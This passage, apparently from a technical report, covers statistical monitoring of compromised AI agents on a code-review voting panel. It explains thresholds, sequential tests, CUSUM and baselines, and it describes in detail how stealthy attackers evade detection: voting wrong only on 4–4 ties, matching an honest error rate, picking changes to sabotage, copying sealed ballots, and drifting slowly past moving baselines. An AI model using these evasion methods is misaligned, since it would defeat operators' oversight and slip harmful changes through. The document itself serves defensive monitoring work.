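Using the median matters less when the baseline is clean. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for suspicious messages, not votes, from runs without attacks. Its detector scored 98.68% with the median and MAD and 97.87% with an ordinary Gaussian threshold, on a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are right. The gap is probably small because clean runs contain no attackers to mask one another. Values of *k* between 2 and 4 worked best.

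For a software panel, comparison against a fixed baseline is probably the best main test, as long as the operator measures the baseline by running clean copies of the same models on the same changes. Any rise in difficulty then shows up in the baseline too.

### When the MAD is zero

The MAD is a poor basis for a threshold on a single yes-or-no vote, because it is 0 whenever a majority decides. An agent's deviation from the panel's decision is 0 if it agreed and 1 if it didn't, so a 7–2 vote gives seven zeros and two ones. The median is 0, and seven of the nine distances from it are also 0, so the MAD is 0. This holds for any majority decision, because more than half the agents agree with it. The threshold is then 0 whatever the value of *k*, so the detector flags every dissenter, just as the simplest detector does, and has the same false alarm rate of 19.7%.

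Adding up a few votes can still leave a MAD of zero. This happens whenever at least five of the nine agents have the same score, which on an honest panel is about 44% of the time after five checked votes. An operator can wait for a longer record or set a minimum for the spread, as Chen and colleagues do. For counts of wrong votes, a natural minimum is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce, which is 2.8 over 50 votes.

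### How many flags are right

If compromised agents are rare, even a detector with good error rates can be wrong about most of the agents it flags. Suppose 1% of agents are compromised, the false alarm rate is 1% and the power is 90%. Among 10,000 agents, the detector flags 90 of the 100 compromised agents and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 189 flagged agents, or about 48%, are compromised.

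The general formula, with π as the share of agents that are compromised, is

$$\Pr(\text{compromised} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false alarm rate}}$$

If one agent in ten is compromised, 91% of flags are right, but this falls to 8% if only one in a thousand is compromised. Operators rarely know what share of agents is compromised, so it is worth trying several values.

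Reducing false alarms helps much more than increasing power. With 1% of agents compromised, perfect power would raise the share of correct flags only from 48% to 50%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 90%. But to be 95% confident of a rate that low, an operator would need to see no false alarms in about 3,000 clean test records.

Some false alarms come from the software around the agents. In the panels that Acharya and colleagues tested, the software gave a score of zero to answers it couldn't read. This happened to as many as 33% of the smallest model's answers on one set of multilingual prompts. A voting panel should record an unreadable answer as a missing vote, or an honest agent with untidy formatting will look like an attacker.

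### Testing nine agents at once

The detector tests each of the nine agents at a 1% false alarm rate. If false alarms are independent across agents, the chance of at least one on an honest panel is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%.

The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-alarm rate the operator wants for the whole panel by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among nine agents to at most 1%, it sets each agent's rate at 1%/9, or about 0.11%. This works even if the agents' errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the operator repeats the tests every week, the correction has to count those tests too.

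A stricter limit on false alarms lowers power. With the fixed baseline, keeping each agent's false-alarm rate under 1% means flagging agents with 18 or more wrong votes out of 50, and keeping it under 0.11% raises that threshold to 20. The higher threshold reduces power from 98% to 94% against an agent that reverses half its votes, and from 49% to 27% against one that reverses a quarter of them.

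### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *C*ₘ be the cost of missing a compromised agent and *C*_f the cost of accusing an honest one. If an agent with a given score has probability *q* of being compromised, ignoring it costs *qC*ₘ on average and flagging it costs (1 − *q*)*C*_f. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$q > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

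If missing an attacker is ten times as bad as making a false accusation, the operator should flag any agent whose probability of being compromised is above 1/11, or about 9%. The table applies this threshold to the 50 checked votes, assuming that 1% of agents are compromised and that each one reverses a quarter of its votes.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false accusation | Flag at | False alarm rate | Power | Flags that are right |
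|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 wrong votes | 0.09% | 27% | 75% |
| 10 | 17 wrong votes | 1.4% | 61% | 30% |
| 100 | 14 wrong votes | 11% | 88% | 7% |

The operator can estimate the harm from a miss using the panel's error rate. A lone agent that reverses a quarter of its votes at random lowers the nine-agent panel's accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly seven more wrong decisions per 1,000 changes. If each wrong decision does one and a half times as much harm as investigating an honest agent, a miss does about ten times as much harm as a false alarm over those 1,000 changes. The ratio is higher if other agents are already compromised, or if the attacker saves its reversed votes for the most important changes. An operator who weighs false accusations this way doesn't need the Bonferroni correction as well, because the calculation already counts each one.

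One detector can catch more attackers than another simply because its threshold is lower. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared single AI reviewers of financial memos with teams of them. The teams' results were consistent with a lower threshold for raising an alarm and no better ability to tell good memos from bad ones. Anyone comparing two detectors should set them to the same false alarm rate before comparing how many attackers each one catches.

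The harm from a false accusation also depends on what happens after an agent is flagged, so one detector can have two thresholds. Chen and colleagues send an agent's work for extra review once its score passes 1.2 on their scale, and isolate the agent only after two consecutive scores of 2 or more. On the software panel, the operator could have a person look at an agent's recent votes once it reaches 14 wrong, and wait for 20 before taking any action that could remove an honest reviewer from the panel.

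## Collecting evidence over many votes

With 50 checked votes per agent, the fixed baseline catches almost every agent that reverses half its votes, but only about half of those that reverse a quarter. Catching subtler attackers takes more checked votes, and the number needed depends on how often a compromised agent is wrong compared with an honest one.

### The error rate of a compromised agent

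Let ε be the probability that an honest agent votes wrongly, and let *q* be the flip probability, which is how often a compromised agent reverses the vote it would honestly have cast. A compromised agent casts a wrong vote in two cases. Either it would have been wrong anyway and leaves its vote alone, which has probability ε(1 − *q*), or it would have been right and reverses its vote, which has probability (1 − ε)*q*. Its error rate δ is the sum of the two:

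$$\delta = \varepsilon(1-q) + (1-\varepsilon)q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

On the nine-agent panel, ε is 0.2, so δ = 0.2 + 0.6*q*. An agent that flips a tenth of its votes is therefore wrong 26% of the time.

The factor 1 − 2ε appears because some flips turn a mistake into a correct vote. If a change is so hard that honest agents can only guess, ε is 0.5 and the factor is zero. A compromised agent is then wrong as often as an honest one, however many votes it flips. Votes on such changes can't help the detector, although an attacker wins them most easily.

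### How many votes it takes

Suppose the right answer to every change eventually becomes known, and the operator wants a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a standard formula for the number of votes *N*:

$$N = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} + z_\beta\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}{\delta-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here *z*_α is 2.33 for a 1% false alarm rate and *z*_β is 1.28 for 90% power. If the agent flips 10% of its votes, the top of the fraction is 2.33 × 0.400 + 1.28 × 0.439, or 1.49, and the bottom is 0.06. The ratio is 24.9, and its square is about 620.

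| Flip probability | Error rate | Checked votes needed | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 28 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 35% | 106 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 26% | 620 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 21.2% | 14,700 | 8.1 |

The formula relies on a normal curve, which fits a handful of votes poorly. For an agent that always flips its vote, an exact calculation requires nine votes instead of six, and flags the agent if six or more of the nine are wrong.

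The number of votes needed grows roughly as 1/*q*² because the expected number of extra mistakes grows with the number of votes, *N*, while the noise grows with √*N*. Over *N* votes, an agent that flips with probability *q* makes on average 0.6*qN* more mistakes than an honest one. Luck alone makes an honest agent's count vary by a standard deviation of 0.4√*N*. With a flip probability of 10%, 100 votes produce an average of six extra mistakes against a standard deviation of four, which could easily be bad luck. Over 620 votes, the average is 37 extra mistakes against a standard deviation of ten. Halving *q* halves the extra mistakes, so the operator needs four times as many votes to get the same ratio of extra mistakes to standard deviation. As a rule of thumb for this panel, *N* is about 5.8/*q*².

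An agent that flips votes is easier to detect when honest agents are more accurate. To detect an agent that flips 10% of its votes, the operator needs about 220 checked votes if honest agents are right 90% of the time, and about 7,900 if they are right 60% of the time.

The last column of the table shows how many wrong decisions a lone attacker adds before the test is likely to catch it, assuming that it flips its votes at random and the other eight agents are honest. The total rises as the attacker flips less often. If it flips a tenth as often, it adds a tenth as many wrong decisions per vote but takes about a hundred times as long to catch, so it adds about ten times as many in all. An attacker that chooses which votes to flip could do more harm.

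If the company checks 20 changes a week, it needs about seven months to collect 620 votes and 14 years to collect 14,700, by which time it will have replaced the agent many times. Using the Bonferroni correction to keep the false alarm rate at 1% for the whole panel raises the 620 to about 890. The calculation assumes that the operator knows the honest error rate exactly. An agent that flips 2% of its votes is wrong only 1.2 percentage points more often than an honest one, and a slightly harder batch of changes could easily raise an honest agent's error rate by as much.

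### Testing after every vote

The formula assumes that the operator waits for all *N* votes and tests once. Few operators would wait seven months before testing. If they instead run the same test after every vote, false alarms accumulate, and over a long enough record the test will flag every honest agent.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms from methods for detecting changes in an AI judge's scoring. A rolling z-test, the usual choice in industry, repeatedly checks whether recent scores differ too much from earlier ones. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams of scores from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

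Wald (1945) solved the problem in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* with a test that allows a decision after every observation. On the software panel, the test works as follows.

1. Choose the two error rates to tell apart. Here they are 20% for an honest agent and 50% for one that flips half its votes.
2. Start with a ratio of 1. After each checked vote, multiply it by the probability that a compromised agent would vote that way, divided by the probability that an honest one would. A wrong vote multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a right vote multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.
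3. Flag the agent if the ratio reaches the power divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.9/0.01 = 90.
4. Clear the agent if the ratio falls to the probability of missing an attacker divided by the probability of not flagging an honest agent, which is 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1.
5. Otherwise, wait for the next vote.

Five wrong votes in a row bring the ratio to 98 and flag the agent, while five right votes in a row bring it to 0.095 and clear it. Most records are more mixed, and on average the test needs about 18 votes to decide about an agent that flips half its votes and 12 for an honest one, compared with 28 for the fixed test. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Their proof applies when the agent's rate of wrong votes is one of two known values,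 so it doesn't guarantee the same saving against an attacker that flips more or less often than the operator assumed.

Clearing an agent makes little sense if an attacker might compromise it next month. The operator can instead drop the lower limit and keep multiplying for as long as the agent serves. An honest agent's ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many votes it casts. In general, to keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the operator sets the upper limit at 1/α.

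*E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to single runs of an AI agent. A separate verifier model scores the run after each step, and the method raises an alarm once the scores look sufficiently more like those of failed runs than those of successful ones. The guarantee requires knowing how often each score occurs in both kinds of run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) also describes a variant that sets the alarm limit from a sample of past runs. This variant can catch more failures, but an unlucky sample could cause more false alarms than intended.

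### The cumulative-sum test

If the ratio never resets, an agent's earlier honest votes delay detection too long. After 100 honest votes, the ratio is typically about one in 200 million. If an attacker then compromises the agent and flips half its votes, the ratio takes about 107 votes to reach 100, compared with about 21 if it had started from 1.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, fixes this by discarding evidence of past honesty. It uses logarithms, so that the detector adds scores where Wald's test multiplies:

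$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

*S*ₜ is the running score after vote *t*, and *Z*ₜ is the logarithm of the factor from Wald's test. The score starts at zero and never falls below it. When it reaches a limit *h*, the detector flags the agent. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this form of the test to find the step at which a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident.

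On the panel, a wrong vote adds 0.92 and a right vote subtracts 0.47. The ratio is close to two to one, so the detector can add 2 for a wrong vote and subtract 1 for a right one. On that scale, Wald's limit of 90 becomes about 10.

Suppose agent 7 votes honestly on six changes, after which an attacker takes control of it:

| Vote | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
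|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| CUSUM score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Score without the floor | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The honest mistake on vote 2 raises the score to 2, and two right votes bring it back to zero. From vote 7, wrong votes raise the score faster than right votes lower it, and it passes 10 on vote 16, ten votes after the attack began. Without the floor at zero, the score would be only 8 at that point. A longer honest record before the attack would widen the gap between the scores with and without the floor.

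CUSUM keeps testing after every vote, so over a long enough record it will flag every honest agent. The useful measure of its false alarms is the average number of votes before it flags an honest agent.

| Limit | Honest agent | Always flips | Flips half | Flips 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 660 votes | 7 | 18 | 170 |
| 15 | 6,400 votes | 11 | 28 | 670 |

With a limit of 10, a panel of nine honest agents produces a false alarm about every 73 changes. Raising the limit to 15 reduces this to one about every 710 changes, and an agent that flips half its votes is caught only ten votes later. But the higher limit makes an agent that flips 10% of its votes much harder to catch. Such an agent is wrong 26% of the time, and with scores of +2 and −1 the total tends to rise only if an agent is wrong more than a third of the time. The detector therefore catches it only when its wrong votes happen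 to cluster. An operator worried about rare flips should choose scores for a lower error rate and accept slower detection.

For a given false alarm rate, no detector can have an average delay below a certain minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that CUSUM approaches this minimum as false alarms become very rare. Like Wald's test, though, CUSUM has to be set up with the right error rates.

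Detection settings that work for one model may fail on another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers developed two rules for detecting drift in long conversations with GPT-4o mini, then applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM test caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold on a different measure caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. An operator whose panel mixes models should therefore measure each model's honest error rate separately.

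### When the baseline moves

All of these tests compare an agent with a known honest error rate, and that rate can change without an attack. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible causes, including changes to the prompts, model, tools and user feedback. An operator can keep the original baseline and accept false alarms, or update it continually from recent data.

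Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared fixed and moving baselines in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, tracks one measurement over time and raises an alarm when it falls more than two or three standard deviations from its usual average. A fixed baseline takes the average and standard deviation from an initial period, while a moving baseline takes them from a window of the most recent measurements.

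The researchers simulated five agents running GPT-4o mini. Each agent's memory started with the answers to a different share of 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers, and the other ten had answers that changed from time to time, like those to questions about the weather. In each round, every agent asked another agent five questions and saved any useful replies. The agents did not vote. For each round, the researchers condensed all the agents' answers into a single number that moved when the group's behaviour changed, and they charted it.

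The fixed baseline, taken from rounds 100 to 300, raised repeated alarms without any attack because the agents kept learning. Stopping them from learning would have avoided the alarms, but agents that never updated their knowledge fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. A moving baseline over the latest 200 rounds followed the group's natural drift, and the measurements mostly stayed inside its band.

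The researchers then had one agent start giving the other agents a planted phrase instead of an answer. When the agent switched quickly, the charted number jumped and the moving baseline raised several alarms in a row. When it switched slowly, the band moved with the number and the chart raised few alarms. The slow attack also did more lasting damage. The honest agents' accuracy fell sharply after the fast attack and then partly recovered, but after the slow one it declined steadily and settled lower.

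Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each kind to measure how often each attack set off an alarm. To save money, they used a simple program in place of the language model. Fast attacks produced clear spikes in alarms whether the band was two, three or five standard deviations wide on each side. At five, the slow attack was barely distinguishable from no attack on the chart.

They also used such a program to simulate much larger groups. In one with 100,000 agents, each in contact with about 1,000 others, 100 slow attackers planted their phrase in the memories of 57% of the honest agents. The chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without attackers. Other large attacks did raise more alarms. When the group had only 50 questions to discuss, a single attacker reached every honest agent, but in groups of 1,000 or more the chart raised alarms 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as usual.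 An increase that small would be hard to notice without a clean group for comparison.

### Why a moving baseline stops working

A moving baseline treats recent behavior as normal, even when that behavior is an attack. Suppose a detector compares an agent's current error rate with its average over the previous 200 checked votes, and the agent's error rate jumps from 20% to 50%. If the agent stays at 50%, then after 200 more checked votes the average will also be about 50%, and the detector will no longer find a deviation.

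| Votes since the change | Baseline | Gap between the agent and its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30 points |
| 50 | 27.5% | 22.5 points |
| 100 | 35% | 15 points |
| 200 | 50% | none |

After 200 votes, the window contains nothing from before the attack. Helm and colleagues prove that from this point the chance of an alarm is exactly the false alarm rate, so the attack no longer makes an alarm more likely. The proof assumes that the attack changes the average but not the spread. But an agent that is wrong half the time also has a slightly more variable error count, so the result is only approximate for votes.

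The detector has 200 votes in which to detect a sudden change. But an agent that gets worse gradually never moves far from its own recent average, even as it keeps moving further from its original baseline.

Switching to CUSUM doesn't solve this if the test takes its baseline from the same moving window. The score can build up while the change is entering the window, which can catch attacks that a simple chart misses. But once the changed votes fill the window, new votes look normal and add no evidence. A CUSUM test with a fixed baseline keeps accumulating evidence, but it also counts every honest change as evidence and raises false alarms.

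Helm and colleagues formalize this as a trade-off between learning and security. With a moving baseline, legitimate changes do not raise the false alarm rate. But for any window length, a slow enough attack can shift the group's behaviour while keeping the chance of an alarm arbitrarily close to the false alarm rate. With a fixed baseline, a legitimate change larger than the band almost always sets off an alarm.

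The result about slow attacks depends on several assumptions. Without an attack, the measurements must be independent and come from a fixed distribution. Poisoned replies must shift the group in proportion to their number, up to a limit, and their effect in any one round must shrink as they become rarer. There must also be enough attackers for the random variation in their effects to average out. The researchers acknowledge that the first assumption doesn't hold in practice or in their own simulation, and they did not derive the assumptions about poisoned replies from how real agents behave. The simulations are a separate reason to take the problem seriously.

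The theorem also includes the claim that fixed baselines catch slow attacks, but the proof covers only their false alarms. Judging by the sample sizes above, detecting a slow attack could take years if the attacker flips few enough votes.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off applies to every monitor, so that none could both tolerate honest learning and catch all attackers. They have proved this only for the charts they studied. They also conjecture that for any particular attack there is some detector that would catch it.

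### Attacks at random times

An attacker may also act only some of the time. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) studies this in networks of devices, such as robots, that reach agreement by averaging their neighbours' numbers, much as in DeGroot's model. A malicious device decides in each round whether to attack, and can base that decision on its past actions.

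Each honest device receives a trust reading between 0 and 1 with every message. The reading comes from outside the message, for example from a check on where the wireless signal originated. The device adds up the readings for each neighbour and ignores any neighbour whose total falls too far behind the highest. The allowed gap, ξₜ, grows over time to make room for chance variation. If an attack lowers the average reading by at least *G*, and the attacker has made at least *A*ₜ attacks on average by round *t*, then once *GA*ₜ exceeds ξₜ the probability that an honest device still trusts the attacker satisfies

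$$\Pr(\text{missed}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(G A_t - \xi_t)^2}{2(t+1)}\right)$$

More frequent attacks make *A*ₜ grow faster, so the honest devices detect the attacker sooner. They still eventually catch an attacker that gradually attacks less often if its attacks keep adding up faster than the noise.

In simulations with 20 honest and 30 malicious devices, the honest ones identified constant attackers by about round 20 on average. Devices that attacked half the time took longer to identify, but by round 200 the honest devices made almost no mistakes about which devices to trust. As on the voting panel, the attackers that took longer to identify pulled the final result further from the correct value.

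The method works even though most of the devices are malicious, because the trust readings don't depend on what the majority does. A software panel has no wireless signals to check, and the nearest equivalent to them is a supply of votes that someone can compare with the right answers.

### Keeping a fixed set of audit questions

An operator can reduce the conflict between fixed and moving baselines by using them on different votes. The moving baseline covers ordinary votes, where the work varies from month to month. The fixed baseline covers audit questions, which are changes with known answers. Because those answers stay the same, honest learning should not make an agent worse at the audit questions.

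*Who Drifted* used a fixed set of this kind to help show whether an AI judge had changed or the system it was judging had. It compared several tests on the judge's scores for the fixed items. A relative of Wald's test that allows a decision at any time raised false alarms on no more than 3% of unchanged streams. It detected 97% of the changes on one dataset and between 83% and 100% on the other, depending on the type of change. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, also kept false alarms low, but it caught a small shift towards leniency only 8% of the time on one dataset and 40% on the other. CUSUM-type tests are therefore not always better for small changes, and it makes sense to try both kinds on records with a known change.

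With both baselines running, the combination of alarms suggests where to look first:

| Moving baseline, ordinary votes | Fixed baseline, audit questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The work has changed |
| No alarm | Alarm | The agent has drifted slowly |
| Alarm | Alarm | The agent has changed suddenly |
| No alarm | No alarm | No change, or one too small or too well hidden to detect |

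Giving the audit questions to a clean copy of the current model helps to tell an attack on an agent from a supplier's update, since an update changes both the agent's copy and the clean one. A trojan that came with the update would also affect both copies, so this test can't distinguish it from an ordinary update.

The operator should also test the ordinary votes in two ways, with a simple threshold chart to catch large, sudden changes and with CUSUM to catch smaller ones that last. Helm and colleagues suggest this pairing because an attack slow enough to get past one may not get past the other, although they did not test the combination. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, the operator should set the rate for each of the three tests to about a third of a percent.

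The fixed baseline has to come from a period when no attacker was active. If the operator resets it after every alarm, an attacker's behaviour becomes part of what counts as normal. It is safer to investigate each alarm and measure a new baseline only after confirming that the change was legitimate.

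## What vote statistics miss when attackers imitate honest voters

When neither baseline raises an alarm, the panel may be clean, or an attacker may be voting enough like an honest agent to avoid detection. How much harm that attacker can do depends on which features of its votes the detector records.

### The limit on any test

Every detector flags some possible voting records and not others. If compromised agents produce each record with the same probability as honest agents do, the detector's power equals its false alarm rate at any threshold. Using a more sophisticated statistic or a longer record doesn't change this.

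Control engineers have a name for this. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector catches it more often than it raises false alarms. This happens exactly when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is zero. For a voting record, this divergence, *D*, is the average amount that each vote by a compromised agent adds to the logarithm of Wald's ratio. When *D* is small but not zero, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits every possible test on *N* independent votes:

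$$\text{power} - \text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{N D}{2}}$$

An agent that flips 2% of its votes is wrong 21.2% of the time instead of 20%, which makes *D* about 0.00044. After 50 checked votes, no test of the agent's error rate can have a probability of catching it that is more than 10.5 percentage points above the test's false alarm rate.

Attackers can hide by imitating honest voters because honest agents are unpredictable. Chu explains that classical methods for tolerating faulty computers assume programs are deterministic and others can verify their behaviour, so a single wrong output reveals a fault. But two honest language-model agents may vote differently on the same change. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts both honest malfunction and deliberate manipulation as Byzantine, because the other agents can't tell them apart.

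*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) studies how much damage an attacker can do at a given level of stealth. On a panel, the answer depends on what the record contains. If it contains every agent's vote and the right answer for every change, an attacker that imitates honest voters well enough to leave the joint distribution of votes and answers unchanged does no harm on average, because the panel's error rate depends only on that distribution. To do harm without being detected, an attacker has to match the features that the detector uses and deviate in others.

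### An attacker that lies only on ties

Suppose agent 7 knows the right answer to every change and sees the other eight votes before casting its own. It votes correctly unless the others are tied 4–4, and then it votes for the wrong answer. Eight honest agents tie on only 4.6% of changes, so agent 7 votes wrongly only that often.

| | Honest agent | Agent 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong votes | 20% | 4.6% |
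| Votes against the panel's decision | 19.7% | 1.0% |
| Wrong votes when the other eight are tied | 20% | 100% |
| Panel's error rate with this agent as the ninth member | 2.0% | 5.6% |

Agent 7 does as much harm as an agent that votes wrongly every time, because a vote changes the decision only on a tie. If the ninth agent is wrong on a share *w* of the ties, the increase in the panel's error rate is

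$$4.6\% \times (w - 0.2)$$

At *w* = 1 this is 3.7 points, the full difference between 2.0% and 5.6%. None of the agent's other votes affects the result.

A detector that looks for too many wrong votes, or too many votes against the panel, would rank agent 7 as the best member. An aggregator that weights votes by track record would give it extra weight. A more careful detector might flag agent 7 as suspiciously accurate, but the agent can easily avoid this by also voting wrongly on 16% of the changes where the others are not tied. Its overall error rate is then exactly 20%, the same as an honest agent's. Those extra mistakes never change a decision, so the panel is still wrong 5.6% of the time.

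Voting this way takes little skill, since on an approve-or-reject question an attacker only has to count up to four votes. *Can AI Agents Agree?* gave its Byzantine agents a similar conditional rule in a plain English prompt, which told them to appear cooperative and to vote to stop only if the honest agents had already reached agreement. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets a harder version of the task, in which a model has to work out whether a false ballot would improve the outcome under various voting rules.

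### Sealing the votes and scoring the ties

Agent 7 can't carry out this attack if all nine agents vote without seeing each other's votes. *TRUST* (2026), a proposed system for auditing AI reasoning, hides the votes by collecting them in two stages. Each auditor first submits a hash, a short code computed from its vote and a random number. After the deadline, it reveals the vote and the number, and the system checks that they produce the same code. Without the random number, anyone could compute the codes for the two possible votes and see which one matched.

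The system also penalizes auditors that never reveal their votes. Without that rule, agent 7 could commit to the wrong answer every time, wait for the other eight to reveal, and reveal its own vote only if they were tied, and the panel would again be wrong 5.6% of the time. A software panel should therefore count a missing reveal against an agent.

An attacker could also get around the seal by submitting a copy of someone else's sealed ballot without knowing its contents. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) proves that, if the encryption is secure, nobody can tell before the reveal which of two possible ballots an honest voter submitted, but this secrecy doesn't stop copying. On the nine-agent panel, an agent that always copied one honest colleague would have an ordinary 20% error rate and raise the panel's error rate to 3.3%, because that colleague's mistakes would count twice. Including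 the agent's name in the hash prevents this, since a copied hash would carry the wrong name.

If the operator can't seal the votes, they can score ties separately, provided the right answers eventually become known. An attacker that needs to see eight votes has to vote last, so the operator can find the changes on which the first eight votes split 4–4 and score only the last vote. Agent 7 gets all of these wrong, while an honest agent gets 20% wrong. Ties come up about once in 22 decisions, so 130 decisions include about six. An honest agent would get all six wrong about once in 16,000 such records. Three wrong votes in three ties would be enough to flag an agent at a 1% false alarm rate, and 115 decisions have a 90% chance of including at least three ties.

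This test works only if the log records the order of the votes. For each of the five agents on the winning side of a 5–4 decision, the other eight votes are split 4–4. While agent 7 follows its simple rule, every 5–4 decision is wrong, because agent 7 never casts a vote that would produce a correct one. The honest agents on the winning side made ordinary mistakes, but they also appear to have voted wrongly on every tie. An honest panel gets four in five of its 5–4 decisions right, so the operator would see that something was wrong with the panel but would not know which agent to blame. Agent 7 is on the wrong side of 83% of these decisions, compared with 52% for each honest agent. Detecting that difference with a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power would take about 500 decisions.

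Once the operator scores ties separately, agent 7 has to vote correctly on 80% of them to look honest, and the panel's error rate falls back to 2.0%.

### Choosing which changes to get wrong

Sealing the votes doesn't hide the change under review, so an attacker that knows the right answer can still choose when to vote wrong. Suppose agent 7 is wrong on exactly a fifth of all changes, like an honest agent, but picks the fifth it cares about. The panel is then wrong on 5.6% of those changes and 1.0% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 2.0%, but more of the errors fall on the changes the attacker chose, which could be enough to get a back door approved.

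If some changes are harder than others, the attacker can also add mistakes. In the earlier mix, honest agents can only guess on a quarter of the changes, and an honest panel is wrong 12.6% of the time. An attacker that can recognise the hard changes votes wrongly on 80% of them and correctly on all the easy ones. This gives it an ordinary error rate of 20%, but raises the panel's error rate to 14.6%. An agent that always votes wrongly raises the panel's rate to 16.3%, so the imitator does more than half of the possible harm.

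The attacker might do better still by running its own copies of the panel's models to predict their votes. If the votes were fully predictable, the attacker would know about each tie in advance and the seal would be useless. Real models vary from run to run, so the predictions would be imperfect, but the operator still shouldn't publish which models and prompts the panel uses.

### How many reversed votes leave no information

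Research on sensor networks covers the opposite case, in which there are many attackers but they can only reverse their own judgments. In the work that Abrardo and colleagues review, the attackers also don't cooperate.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, worked out how many compromised agents it takes to make the reports worthless. For the software panel, let *g* be the probability that an agent's honest judgment is to approve a good change, and *b* the same probability for a bad change. Each agent is compromised with probability π, and the aggregator doesn't know which ones are. A compromised agent reverses an approval with probability *q*_A and a rejection with probability *q*_R.

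1. A good change gets an approval from a given agent with probability (1 − π)*g* + π[*g*(1 − *q*_A) + (1 − *g*)*q*_R]. The first term covers honest agents and the second covers compromised ones.
2. The formula for a bad change is the same, with *b* in place of *g*.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives the only thing the aggregator can learn from, which is how much likelier a good change is to get an approval:

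$$(g-b)\,\big[\,1-\pi\,(q_A+q_R)\,\big]$$

4. The difference is zero when π = 1/(*q*_A + *q*_R). Neither probability can exceed 1, so the smallest share that makes it zero is one half, with every compromised agent reversing every vote.

At that point, good and bad changes produce the same distribution of votes, so the aggregator can do no better than ignore the votes and rely on how common bad changes usually are. This is the same limit as before, applied to changes instead of agents.

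Attackers that only push for approval are much weaker. The "always yes" attack, which *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) analyses for radio networks, has *q*_R = 1 and *q*_A = 0, so the share needed is 100%. As long as one agent might be honest, the aggregator can still learn something from a rejection. Attackers that know the right answer are stronger. The aggregator learns nothing from a single decision if each agent on the software panel has a 37.5% chance of being one of them, which is the limit worked out earlier.

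An aggregator that analyzes many decisions together can detect two camps that usually disagree, even when half the agents reverse every vote. As with Dawid and Skene's method, the votes alone don't show which camp is honest, but a few questions with known answers would.

### Whether an attacker should always lie

Whether an uninformed attacker does the most harm by always reversing its vote depends on what the aggregator knows. If the operator of the software panel knows that agent 7 always reverses its judgment, the operator can reverse the vote back and learn as much from it as from an honest vote.

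| Agent 7's behaviour | Panel wrong, simple majority | Panel wrong, aggregator knows the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Always reverses its own judgment | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Votes at random | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Random votes do less harm under a simple majority, but the aggregator can't correct them, so it can only ignore them and rely on the other eight agents.

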